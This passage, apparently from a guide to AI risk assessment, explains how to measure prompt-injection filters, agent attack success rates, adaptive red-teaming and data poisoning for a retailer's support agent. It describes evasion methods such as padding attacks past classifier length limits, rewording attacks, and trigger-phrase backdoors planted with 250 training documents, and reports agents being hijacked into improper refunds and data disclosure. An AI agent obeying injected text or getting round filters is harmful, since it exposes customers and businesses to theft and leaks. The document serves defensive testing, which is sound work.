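That cost may still be worth paying. If the agent would obey 10% of hostile messages and a hijack costs $12,000, each hostile message costs the retailer $1,200 on average. The filter's low precision makes automatic blocking a bad idea here, but the filter can still be useful. The larger worry is that reviewers who see one real attack per 106 alarms will stop looking carefully. If they recognised only 70% of the attacks the filter flagged, the filter and reviewers together would stop 40 of the 60 attacks.

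The retailer could also make false alarms less disruptive. The agent could answer flagged messages as usual but need approval to issue a refund, so most customers whose messages were flagged would notice nothing. Or the retailer could check fewer messages. *Evaluating Deception* points out that checking only high-value decisions raises the base rate. The support agent issues about 30,000 refunds a year. If the filter checked only the messages behind those refunds, and all 60 attacks led to a refund request, it would catch 57 attacks and raise about 300 false alarms, for a precision of 16%. It would miss any attack that aimed to steal data instead.

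Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. A sensible way to set it is to start with the number of alarms staff can handle. If they can review ten a day, the retailer can accept a false positive rate of 0.6%. The tester scores a large sample of the retailer's harmless mail, sets the threshold so that 0.6% of the sample scores above it, and then measures recall at that threshold.

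The sample has to come from the retailer. Biswas set the thresholds of three released classifiers to give a 1% false positive rate on one public set of harmless prompts, then applied the same thresholds to other material. One classifier flagged 40% of harmless documents. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the classifier and the type of attack.

Blocking high scores automatically and sending middling scores to a person works only if the filter's mistakes get middling scores, and they often don't. The most accurate classifier that Shire and Kim trained gave 32% of the harmless but security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or more. In Biswas's tests, the attacks that the three classifiers missed scored below 0.03, partly because the thresholds were themselves below 0.03. A reviewer who saw only scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would have seen none of those attacks.

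### Tests on the text that agents read

Public benchmarks often consist of prompts or documents, whereas a retrieval filter screens order records and confirmation messages. To measure how much this difference matters, Liu tested fifteen classifiers and two judges on two simulated agent environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, so it more closely matches the support agent.

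Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, so he knew every result was harmless. He then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled any result that had changed as hostile. In the τ-bench version, the attacks were in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The table shows five of the classifiers and their recall on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and coding answers. The false positive rates use each classifier's default threshold, while the recall figures use a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the same test.

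| Classifier | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

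A buyer who chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which was trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs and caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text in the format that agents read, did best on both agent tests. An assessor should ask the vendor what the training data looked like and distrust a score on any benchmark that resembles that data.

False positives also add up over a task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless results on AgentDojo, including a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated. Since one flagged result is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have blocked 60% of tasks. The share of tasks blocked is the more useful figure for an agent that makes several tool calls per customer.

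A filter that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. Horizon-Labs raised none on AgentDojo, but the test had only 339 harmless results, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.9%. At the retailer's volume, that rate would produce more than 5,000 false alarms a year.

Filters can perform much worse when a test mixes several kinds of text. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on a deliberately varied mixture, and concluded that none of them could support automatic blocking under those conditions.

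Biswas tested whether the attacks that filters miss are mostly ones the agent would have ignored anyway, which would make the misses matter less. In runs against two small open models, the missed attacks succeeded about as often as the ones the classifiers caught, at roughly 40% in most comparisons. This is close to the independent case, in which an assessor may multiply the filter's and the agent's failure rates, but results from two models are weak evidence about the retailer's model.

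### A comparison of tool-call defences

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared six defences, including their own, TAS, for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o in AgentDojo. TAS scores each tool call with pattern rules and a model's rating, and rejects the call if its estimated risk exceeds what remains of a risk budget for the whole task. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how far each defence reduced the number of successful attacks.

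| Defence | Method | Reported false positive rate | Reported false negative rate | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.3% | 47.5% | |
| Progent | Policies on permitted tool calls | 37.3% | 46.5% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Rules, and isolation of injected text | 69.4% | 15.8% | 67% |
| Firewalls | Checks on tool inputs and outputs | 47.2% | 12.7% | 73% |
| GuardAgent | A second agent that checks actions | 65.1% | 5.0% | 89% |
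| Sentinel | Interception of sensitive operations | 89.8% | 5.0% | 90% |
| TAS | Risk budget for each task | 36.7% | 3.9% | 92% |

The first row, for an agent with no defence, shows that the columns are mislabelled. This agent flags nothing, so its false positive rate should be zero and its false negative rate should be 100%. Pan and colleagues describe the false positive column as the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, but every figure in it equals the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete, which was 43.3% for GPT-4o with no defence. The false negative rates likewise equal the attack success rates, and over half the attacks failed with no defence.

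Comparing each defence with the first row is still informative. Sentinel stopped nearly as many attacks as TAS, but it raised the agent's task failure rate by 47 percentage points. Firewalls stopped fewer attacks but raised the failure rate by only four points. For the retailer, which loses a customer's goodwill with every failed task, Sentinel would be a poor choice despite its low false negative rate.

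The benefit also depends on the model. With the newer GPT-5.2, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and TAS cut this to 1.4%. In tests of its overhead, an agent with TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended one. The retailer would have to decide whether a reduction of 5.4 percentage points justified the extra computation.

### When the system prompt is the filter

Some organisations have no separate filter and rely on the model to recognise a suspicious email. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, March 2026) tested how much this depends on the developer's instructions. Eleven models each judged 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones under ten different system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions. The results show how unstable a model's judgement can be, but they don't measure resistance to prompt injection, because phishing emails aim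 to deceive people and usually contain no instructions for a model.

GPT-5.2 with a prompt called "balanced" had 81.5% recall and a 22.2% false positive rate. At those rates, the retailer would get about 133,000 false alarms a year and 49 correct ones. GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another. A recall figure for a model-based filter therefore applies only to the prompt tested, and the organisation should repeat the test whenever someone edits the prompt.

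In the more successful prompts, Litvak told the model to check whether the links in an email matched the sender's domain. With one of them, GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall at a 3.8% false positive rate. But 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains, which is unlikely to be true of real mail. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails whose links went elsewhere, such as to a shared document, the same model blocked 72 of them.

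### Attackers who adapt

Most recall figures come from a fixed set of attacks, whose writers were not trying to beat the filter under test. A real attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version passes. Many filters always give the same text the same score, so the attacker can then reuse that version, and recall against this attacker may drop to zero.

Small changes to an attack can get it past a filter. Attackers can defeat the domain check in Litvak's study by registering a domain, which costs about $10 a year, and using it for both the sender's address and the link. Average recall across the 11 models was 84.6% for ordinary phishing and 43.1% for emails that used this trick. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's text, and one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent. Biswas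 used software to reword attacks as innocuous prose, which pushed miss rates close to 100%, and found that some of the reworded attacks still worked.

Few evaluations look for this. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues examined, only one included attackers who adapted to the defence.

To test a filter against an adaptive attacker, the tester starts with attacks known to hijack the agent when the filter is off. The tester then rewrites each one that the filter catches, using only the feedback a real attacker would get. In the retailer's case, the attacker would see only whether a reply or a refund arrives. A rewritten attack counts only if it passes the filter and still hijacks the agent.

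Suppose the tester has 100 working attacks and the filter catches 95. The tester rewrites each of those 95 up to 20 times, and 57 of them eventually get through and work. Recall is 95% against the fixed set and 38% against this tester. The second figure should be reported with the number of rewrites allowed, because a more patient attacker would push it lower. If the retailer then retrains the filter on the successful attacks, the tester has to write new ones, since the old set would measure only whether the filter had memorised them. The tester can also use this approach to attack the whole system.

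### What to report with a filter figure

"Our filter catches 95% of attacks" is too vague to use in a risk profile. The retailer's entry might look like this:

| Item | Retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Filter and settings | Trained classifier on incoming email, with its version and threshold |
| Attack set and date | 100 injections aimed at the support agent, November 2026 |
| Fixed or adaptive | 95% recall on the fixed set; 38% after up to 20 rewrites of each attack |
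| False positives on own traffic | 300 of 30,000 harmless emails (1%), 1 to 18 November |
| Paths not covered | Delivery instructions, supplier manuals, attachments, text beyond the classifier's length limit |
| Delay added | 0.1 seconds per email; 25 minutes if a person reviews it |

With 100 attacks, the 95% is itself uncertain, and the true recall on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

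The length limit is easy to overlook. Several of the classifiers in Liu's study read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is less than a page, so an attacker who knows this can put a page of harmless text before the instruction. Attacks can also bypass the filter entirely through routes such as an agent's stored memory and messages from other agents. For this reason, Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that prompt filtering alone cannot block every route. If a fifth of the retailer's hostile text arrived by routes the filter doesn't check, the filter's recall over all attacks would be 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, even before attackers adapted.

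A filter's delay matters more in some positions than others. Nobody notices an extra second before an email reply, but a filter that adds a second to each tool call delays a ten-call task by ten seconds, which a customer waiting in a chat window will notice. Staff may respond by switching the filter off at busy times, so the assessor should check the logs for periods when it wasn't running.

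## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

Some of the hostile messages that get past the retailer's filter will still fail, because the model ignores them or the payment service refuses the agent's request. The *attack success rate* counts only the attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends so heavily on the attacker, the goal and the number of tries that two careful testers can measure rates of 2% and 30% for the same agent.

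### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down each of the attacker's goals as an event that either happens or doesn't, because a goal like "make the agent misbehave" is too vague to score. For the support agent, suitable goals are to get a refund on an order that doesn't qualify, have another customer's address sent to an outside account, and change a document in the document store.

Each goal needs to be paired with an ordinary task, because an agent encounters hostile text while doing its normal work. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 account of tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the *hijacking scenario* as its basic unit. The agent receives a legitimate task, encounters data containing an attack, and counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. One scenario for the retailer might pair a question about a late parcel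 with hostile text in the order's delivery instructions.

The tester also records the attacker's access. The retailer's attacker is a stranger who can send email and place orders but can't read the system prompt or the filter's scores. Some testers give themselves more access to save time, which is reasonable if they state it. With the extra access, they will probably succeed more often than a stranger would.

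The target should be a copy of the whole deployed system, with the same model version, prompt, documents, permissions, filters and approval steps. The only differences should be that the customers are invented and the payment service moves no money. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried 14 routes of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time before Nandy added four defences and 4.2% afterwards. The defences, which included signing messages between agents and narrowing each agent's access to tools, all changed the software around the models. Attacking one of the models on its own would not have measured either rate, and would have missed every attack that travels in messages between agents.

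Running the test again with the filters off shows how much the retailer depends on them and what it risks if staff switch them off. For example, the attack success rate might rise from 2% to 10%. The 2% figure, measured with the filters on, describes the system in use.

### Deciding what counts as a success

The tester judges whether an attack succeeded by what happened in the environment, and so reads the payment ledger, the outgoing mail and the order database after each run. The agent's reply is poor evidence, because an agent can refuse a refund that it has already issued or announce one that it never requested. Comparing the databases before and after a run also reveals damage that nobody had listed as an attack goal.

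Some attacks succeed only partly. The agent needs a manager's approval to edit the document store, so a hijacked agent can only request an edit. The tester should count these requests separately. Scoring them as failed attacks assumes that managers reject every improper request, and the manager in the earlier example caught only 70%.

Some tests use a stricter definition of success. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition in which attackers had to hijack an agent and also hide this from its user. That condition suits a personal assistant, whose user is the victim. The retailer's attacker may be the customer the agent is answering, and would then need to hide the theft from the retailer's staff instead. The tester should count a theft as a successful attack even if staff could have spotted it, and use the detection measures to assess who would have noticed.

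The tester also needs to record task performance, because an agent that ignored every email would have an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo, the simulated office environments that several of the filter studies used, measures both usefulness and resistance to attack, according to Inspect Evals' guide to running it, *AgentDojo*. Strong defences can reduce task performance only slightly. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against a safeguard for groups of agents on one benchmark. On a separate benchmark, agents with the safeguard completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with individual protection.

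Small losses of this kind are hard to measure. Suppose the support agent correctly resolves 192 of 200 ordinary messages without its filter and 188 with it. That difference of two percentage points could easily be chance with so few messages, but if it is real, it affects 12,000 messages a year.

### The rate and its interval

Suppose the tester writes 50 attacks and runs each one ten times, restoring the system to its starting state between runs. The repetition is necessary because a language model can give different responses to the same text.

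| Goal | Attacks | Runs | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refund | 20 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| Customer's address disclosed | 15 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 4.7% |
| Document changed | 15 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| All goals | 50 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.6% |

The agent also made nine requests to edit documents, and the software held all of them for a manager to review. If managers approved 30% of such requests, about three of those attacks would have succeeded.

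The interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. For the rows with successes, the table uses the *Wilson interval*, which suits small rates. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 500, this gives 1.1% to 3.6%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.8% to 3.2%. It fails when no attack succeeds. After 150 failed attempts, for example, it gives an interval from zero to zero, even though 150 failures don't prove the attack impossible.

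If no attack succeeds in *n* runs, the tester can bound the success rate with the same 3/*n* rule used for false alarms. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so higher rates are implausible. After 150 runs without a success, the upper bound is 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a success.

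The 3/*n* rule is useful for reading announcements. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. By this rule, attackers could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the agents are immune, and the bound doesn't cover kinds of attack that the testers left out.

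Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but ten runs of the same attack are not. The eight improper refunds could have come from eight attacks that each worked once, or from a single attack that worked eight times out of ten. In the second case, the tester has learned only that one attack in 20 works, with an interval of 1% to 24%. The retailer would also have a more urgent problem, because anyone who found that attack could use it repeatedly. The table should therefore come with a count of the attacks that worked at least once. Here, four attacks produced the refunds and two produced the disclosures, so the count is six out of 50.

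The 50 attacks may be variations on a few ideas. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successful attacks may be the same one repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should group their attacks by technique and report the number of groups, because 500 rewordings of one technique are weak evidence about resistance to any other.

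### What happens after many tries

For an attacker who makes *k* independent tries, each with probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At 2% per try, that comes to about 18% in ten tries and 87% in 100.

Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It overestimates the chance when the attacker repeats an attack that reliably fails. In the retailer's test, six of the 50 attacks (12%) worked at least once in ten runs, compared with the predicted 18%. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

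Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, show how large the discrepancy can be. The Decoder reports the measured figures in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten tries but badly wrong for 100, probably because attackers succeed against the easy targets early and the remaining targets rarely fail, however many times they are attacked. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it made 25 attempts at each of five attack goals. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every goal had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each goal would almost certainly have succeeded, so some goals must have been much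 harder than others.

A tester who wants the rate after many tries therefore has to measure it. The tester should fix the number of tries in advance and report the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. The tester should also say whether the tries repeated one attack or used different attacks with the same goal. Using different attacks is closer to what a determined person would do.

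The retailer assumed 60 hostile messages a year. These could come from 60 people who each try once or from one person who tries 60 times and reuses whatever works, and the same 2% can't apply to both cases.

### Attacks written for the system

Testing with a fixed set of attacks also overstates a model's resistance, because developers train their models to resist attacks that are already public. In the best-known demonstration, from January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a team, including testers from the UK AI Security Institute, to write new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

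This result is more convincing because the team wrote its attacks using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then measured them on held-out tasks. Without that separation, the 81% might have reflected attacks that worked only on the tasks used to write them. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the retailer's agent.

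The model is long out of date, so the 81% can't be used to estimate the rate for current ones. The gap between the two figures is still a good reason to distrust a low rate from a fixed set of attacks. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats testing with non-adaptive attacks as a separate step, and assessors should likewise keep adaptive and non-adaptive results separate.

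Newer evidence comes from Gray Swan's competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. Their co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and staff of the US and British government institutes. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently more resistant.

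After the competition, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was much less common. A tester should therefore start with attacks that have beaten resistant models. If the retailer reuses attacks from an old test of a less resistant model, it will get a low success rate that mostly reflects the age of the attacks.

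Suppose two testers spend 40 hours rewriting the most promising attacks on the support agent, seeing only the replies and refunds that a stranger would see. They then run their best attack 40 times, on customer messages they hadn't used while writing it, and get an improper refund 12 times, a rate of 30% with an interval of 18% to 45%. The new messages matter because the best of many attempts is usually partly lucky, so its success rate would be inflated on the messages used to select it.

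The testers should report the 40 hours with the rate, just as a filter's adaptive recall needs the number of rewrites.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Buyers will want to rank models by the many prompt injection results that developers and security companies now publish, but the figures for two OpenAI models show that this is difficult.

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
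|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Successes per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach | Successful attacks on office tasks | 33.3% | 7.6% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September. OpenAI gives the first row as the share of attacks the model resisted, 96.23% and 99.79%. The third row comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor.

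Astra was more resistant than Sol in all three tests, but the size of the difference varied. The attack success rate was lower by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's own test, three in Gray Swan's and four in PromptArmor's. The results differ partly because 15 tries give even a resistant model many chances to fail. OpenAI also ran its test with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against that kind of attacker. Tests with outside attackers are a better guide to how often strangers will succeed.

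A buyer has to match *attacker effort* as well as the number of tries and the origin of the attacks. A script that sends ready-made attacks will do worse than a specialist who has a week to work.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's *goal*. CAISI's average attack success rate of 57% covered five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Some goals had success rates well above the average, and others were far below it. A rate measured with harmless emails therefore describes a different risk from one measured with ransom demands.

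An agent's resistance to prompt injection can depend heavily on its tools. According to VentureBeat, attackers had no success against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even after 200 tries. When the same model operated software through a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries.

Safeguards around the model lowered that last figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's results for the later Opus 4.8, single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. If a buyer compares one company's figure with safeguards to another's without them, the difference partly reflects the safeguards rather than the models.

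Testers can avoid this problem by holding everything constant except the thing under study. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, proposes such a method, based on a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable. To choose between two vendors, the retailer could keep its prompt, tools, filters, goals and number of tries the same and change only the model. It should then give testers equal time to adapt their attacks to each model, because attacks already tuned to the current model would otherwise make the new one look safer than it is.

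### Results for current models

FrontierBreach covers the most models. To build it, PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. The table shows eight of the 22 models, all running at medium effort.

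| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
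| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The ranges are too wide to rank the top models with confidence. Those for the two Gemini models overlap heavily, as do those for Astra and the two Claude models. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is clearer, since Carbon's range ends at 4.6% and Fable's begins at 5.8%. PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which could mean an average over five runs or at least one success in five. The second would give a higher number, so readers should check which is meant before comparing these results with other rates.

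PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it advertises that the benchmark's attacks succeed more often against leading models than those of any rival benchmark. The realistic tasks and published margins still make the benchmark more informative than many single-prompt tests. For the retailer, the bigger drawback is that long financial analyses have little in common with emails about parcels.

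In a Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. OpenAI's figure for Astra, also from Gray Swan and for 15 tries, was 8.5%. If both companies used the same attacks and comparable safeguards, Opus 5 did much better than Astra there, although Astra had the slightly lower rate on FrontierBreach. A retailer choosing between the two models has no good reason to prefer either on this evidence and would learn more from testing its own agent for a few days.

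Published results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 dates from 24 July, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from its system card because recent models resist nearly every attack in them. A vendor may therefore truthfully report a near-perfect score on an old test even though its product is still vulnerable.

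Even a current, independent figure does not measure the chance that an attacker will break into a particular company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which are the percentages of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments. The retailer can use published rates to shortlist models, but it needs the rate for its own agent for its risk profile.

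### Violations that no single action reveals

The test so far depends on the tester recognising a successful attack. This is easy when the goal is a refund on the wrong order, but harder when every action looks routine and the harm depends on earlier actions. For example, sending a reply to a customer is normally safe, but it breaks the retailer's rules if an earlier step copied someone else's address into the draft.

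*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often evaluators miss such cases. It contains 100 business workflows in which the final action breaks a policy only because of earlier steps, each paired with a harmless workflow that ends in the same action. An evaluator that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations (interval 5% to 16%). One that reconstructed the relevant facts, such as what a draft contained and who had approved it, caught 96% (interval 90% to 98%) and passed 94% of the harmless workflows.

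Both evaluators were language models, so two people independently labelled the workflows to check their verdicts. The better evaluator's verdicts closely matched the human labels. The result also held when the researchers replaced the underlying model with four others.

The percentages show what a tester can overlook, but they are not attack success rates, because nobody attacks the agent in these workflows. An attacker could spread a theft over several emails, none of which asks for anything improper on its own, and a tester who checked each action separately would record the attack as failed.

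Common safeguards have the same weakness. The table shows some of those that Cong and colleagues compared.

| Safeguard | Workflows whose outcome broke policy | State-dependent violations left in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 42% | 100% |
| Rules applied to each step | 10% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 7% | 67% |
| GuardAgent | 3% | 39% |

The rules applied to each step look effective in the first column, but they stopped none of the violations that depended on earlier steps. GuardAgent, which reasons about the sequence of actions, did best but still failed to stop 39% of these violations.

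Cong and colleagues also spent four weeks auditing a marketing agent used by an online retailer. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and 8% of outcomes broke policy. The researchers put its "residual risk" at 61%, meaning that a violation remained in 61% of risky workflows. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which is the risk left after controls. The 61% can't be compared directly with the 8% because it covers only risky workflows. It also includes violations that had not yet caused harm, such as an unsent draft email containing confidential prices.

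The support agent's tester can apply this by writing some attacks that unfold over several messages and judging each one on the final state of the databases and outgoing mail, along with the record of the steps the agent took. The same check is also fast and cheap enough to run live on some actions. The audit added a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.0028 per action, so checking all 30,000 of the agent's yearly refunds would cost about $84.

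### What to record in the profile

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs. The retailer's entry could look like this:

| Item | Retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| System and test date | Support agent with filter and approval steps on, with model and prompt versions; 20 November 2026 |
| Attacker | Stranger who can send email and place orders |
| Success rate per try | 2.0% (10 of 500 runs; 95% interval 1.1% to 3.6%) |
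| Success within ten tries | 12% (6 of 50 attacks; 95% interval 6% to 24%) |
| After 40 hours of adaptation | 30% for the best attack (12 of 40 runs; 95% interval 18% to 45%) |
| Worst goal reached | Another customer's address sent to an outside account (2 of 150 runs) |
| Requests held for approval | 9 attempts to edit documents |
| Ordinary messages resolved | 188 of 200 (94%) |

The entry reports the attackers' most harmful goal on its own line because an average across goals would hide it. Attackers obtained refunds more often than addresses, but the retailer can limit its losses from refunds and can't take back a disclosed address. The date and versions let readers tell whether the entry is out of date. The retailer should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt or tools.

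The entry contains three success rates because the retailer faces more than one kind of attacker. The 2% rate applies to strangers who each send one known attack, and the 30% rate applies to someone who has spent a week studying this agent. An estimate of yearly incidents depends heavily on how many of the 60 hostile messages come from each kind of attacker.

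## Measuring data poisoning and drift

The measurements so far describe the support agent as it was in November 2026, and they can go out of date even if the retailer doesn't change the agent. A supplier might upload a poisoned manual, customers might start asking about different things, or the vendor might replace the model. Only data poisoning requires an attacker, but both poisoning and drift can change the agent's behaviour after the retailer has approved it. Assessors therefore measure both by recording the system's state at approval and repeating the measurements later.

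That record is the *baseline*. The support agent's baseline includes the model and prompt versions, the share of messages in each category, the agent's decisions on 200 ordinary messages and the results of the 500 attack runs. It also includes a *hash* of every document in the store. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The retailer should keep the individual results as well as the percentages, so that a later tester can see which attacks have started to work.

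A baseline can't reveal a problem that existed when the baseline was recorded. If the store contained a poisoned manual when the retailer computed the hashes, that manual will pass every later comparison.

### Poisoned documents

The retailer can measure poisoning most easily in the document store, because it controls the store and can test it. The table lists four measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Retailer's result |
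|---|---|---|
| Verified origin | Documents that match the hash supplied by a known source, divided by all documents | 1,640 of 2,000 (82%) |
| Sources open to outsiders | Number of sources that the agent reads and outsiders can write to | 3: email, order records and document store |
| Time to removal | Days from a bad document's entry until no copy remains | Median of 18 days |
| Planted documents | Test documents that the agent obeyed, divided by test documents submitted | 2 of 20 (10%) |

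*Verified origin* shows that a document came from a particular source and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the document is safe, because an attacker may have taken over the supplier's account. The share of documents that are unverified can also understate the agent's exposure. The 360 unverified documents are mostly product manuals, and if the agent consults manuals more than anything else, these documents could supply 40% of the passages it reads. The retailer should report both the percentage of documents that are unverified and the percentage of passages that come from them.

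Sources that outsiders can write to differ in how long they keep an attacker's text. Text in delivery instructions, like text in documents, lasts longer than text in a single email, because the agent reads the instructions in every later conversation about the order.

To measure the other two, testers used a supplier's account to submit 20 manuals for products that don't exist, each containing a harmless instruction to add a code word to the reply. Only the testers would ask about these products, so no customer was at risk. The upload checks rejected 12 manuals and let eight into the store. Over the next 30 days, staff removed five of them, after 2, 4, 9, 15 and 21 days.

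The five manuals that were found took about ten days to remove on average, but this figure leaves out the three that nobody found. The median for all eight is 18 days, midway between the fourth and fifth removals. If the agent consulted a hostile manual in 30 conversations a day, it would use the manual in 540 conversations over those 18 days. A manual should count as removed only when its text is also gone from the search index and from any notes the agent made from it.

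The testers then rewrote the eight manuals to describe real products, loaded them into a copy of the system and asked 200 ordinary questions. The agent retrieved six of the manuals and followed the planted instructions in two. Two successes in 20 submissions is a rate of 10%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 30%. The intermediate counts show how many attacks the upload checks, the search software and the model each stopped.

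### Why percentages of bad data mislead

The retailer can't run these tests on the data its vendor used to train the model. The vendor might instead offer a reassuring percentage, such as "less than 0.001% of our training data comes from unverified sources". Even that share could be more than enough for an attacker, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

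The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*.

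The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

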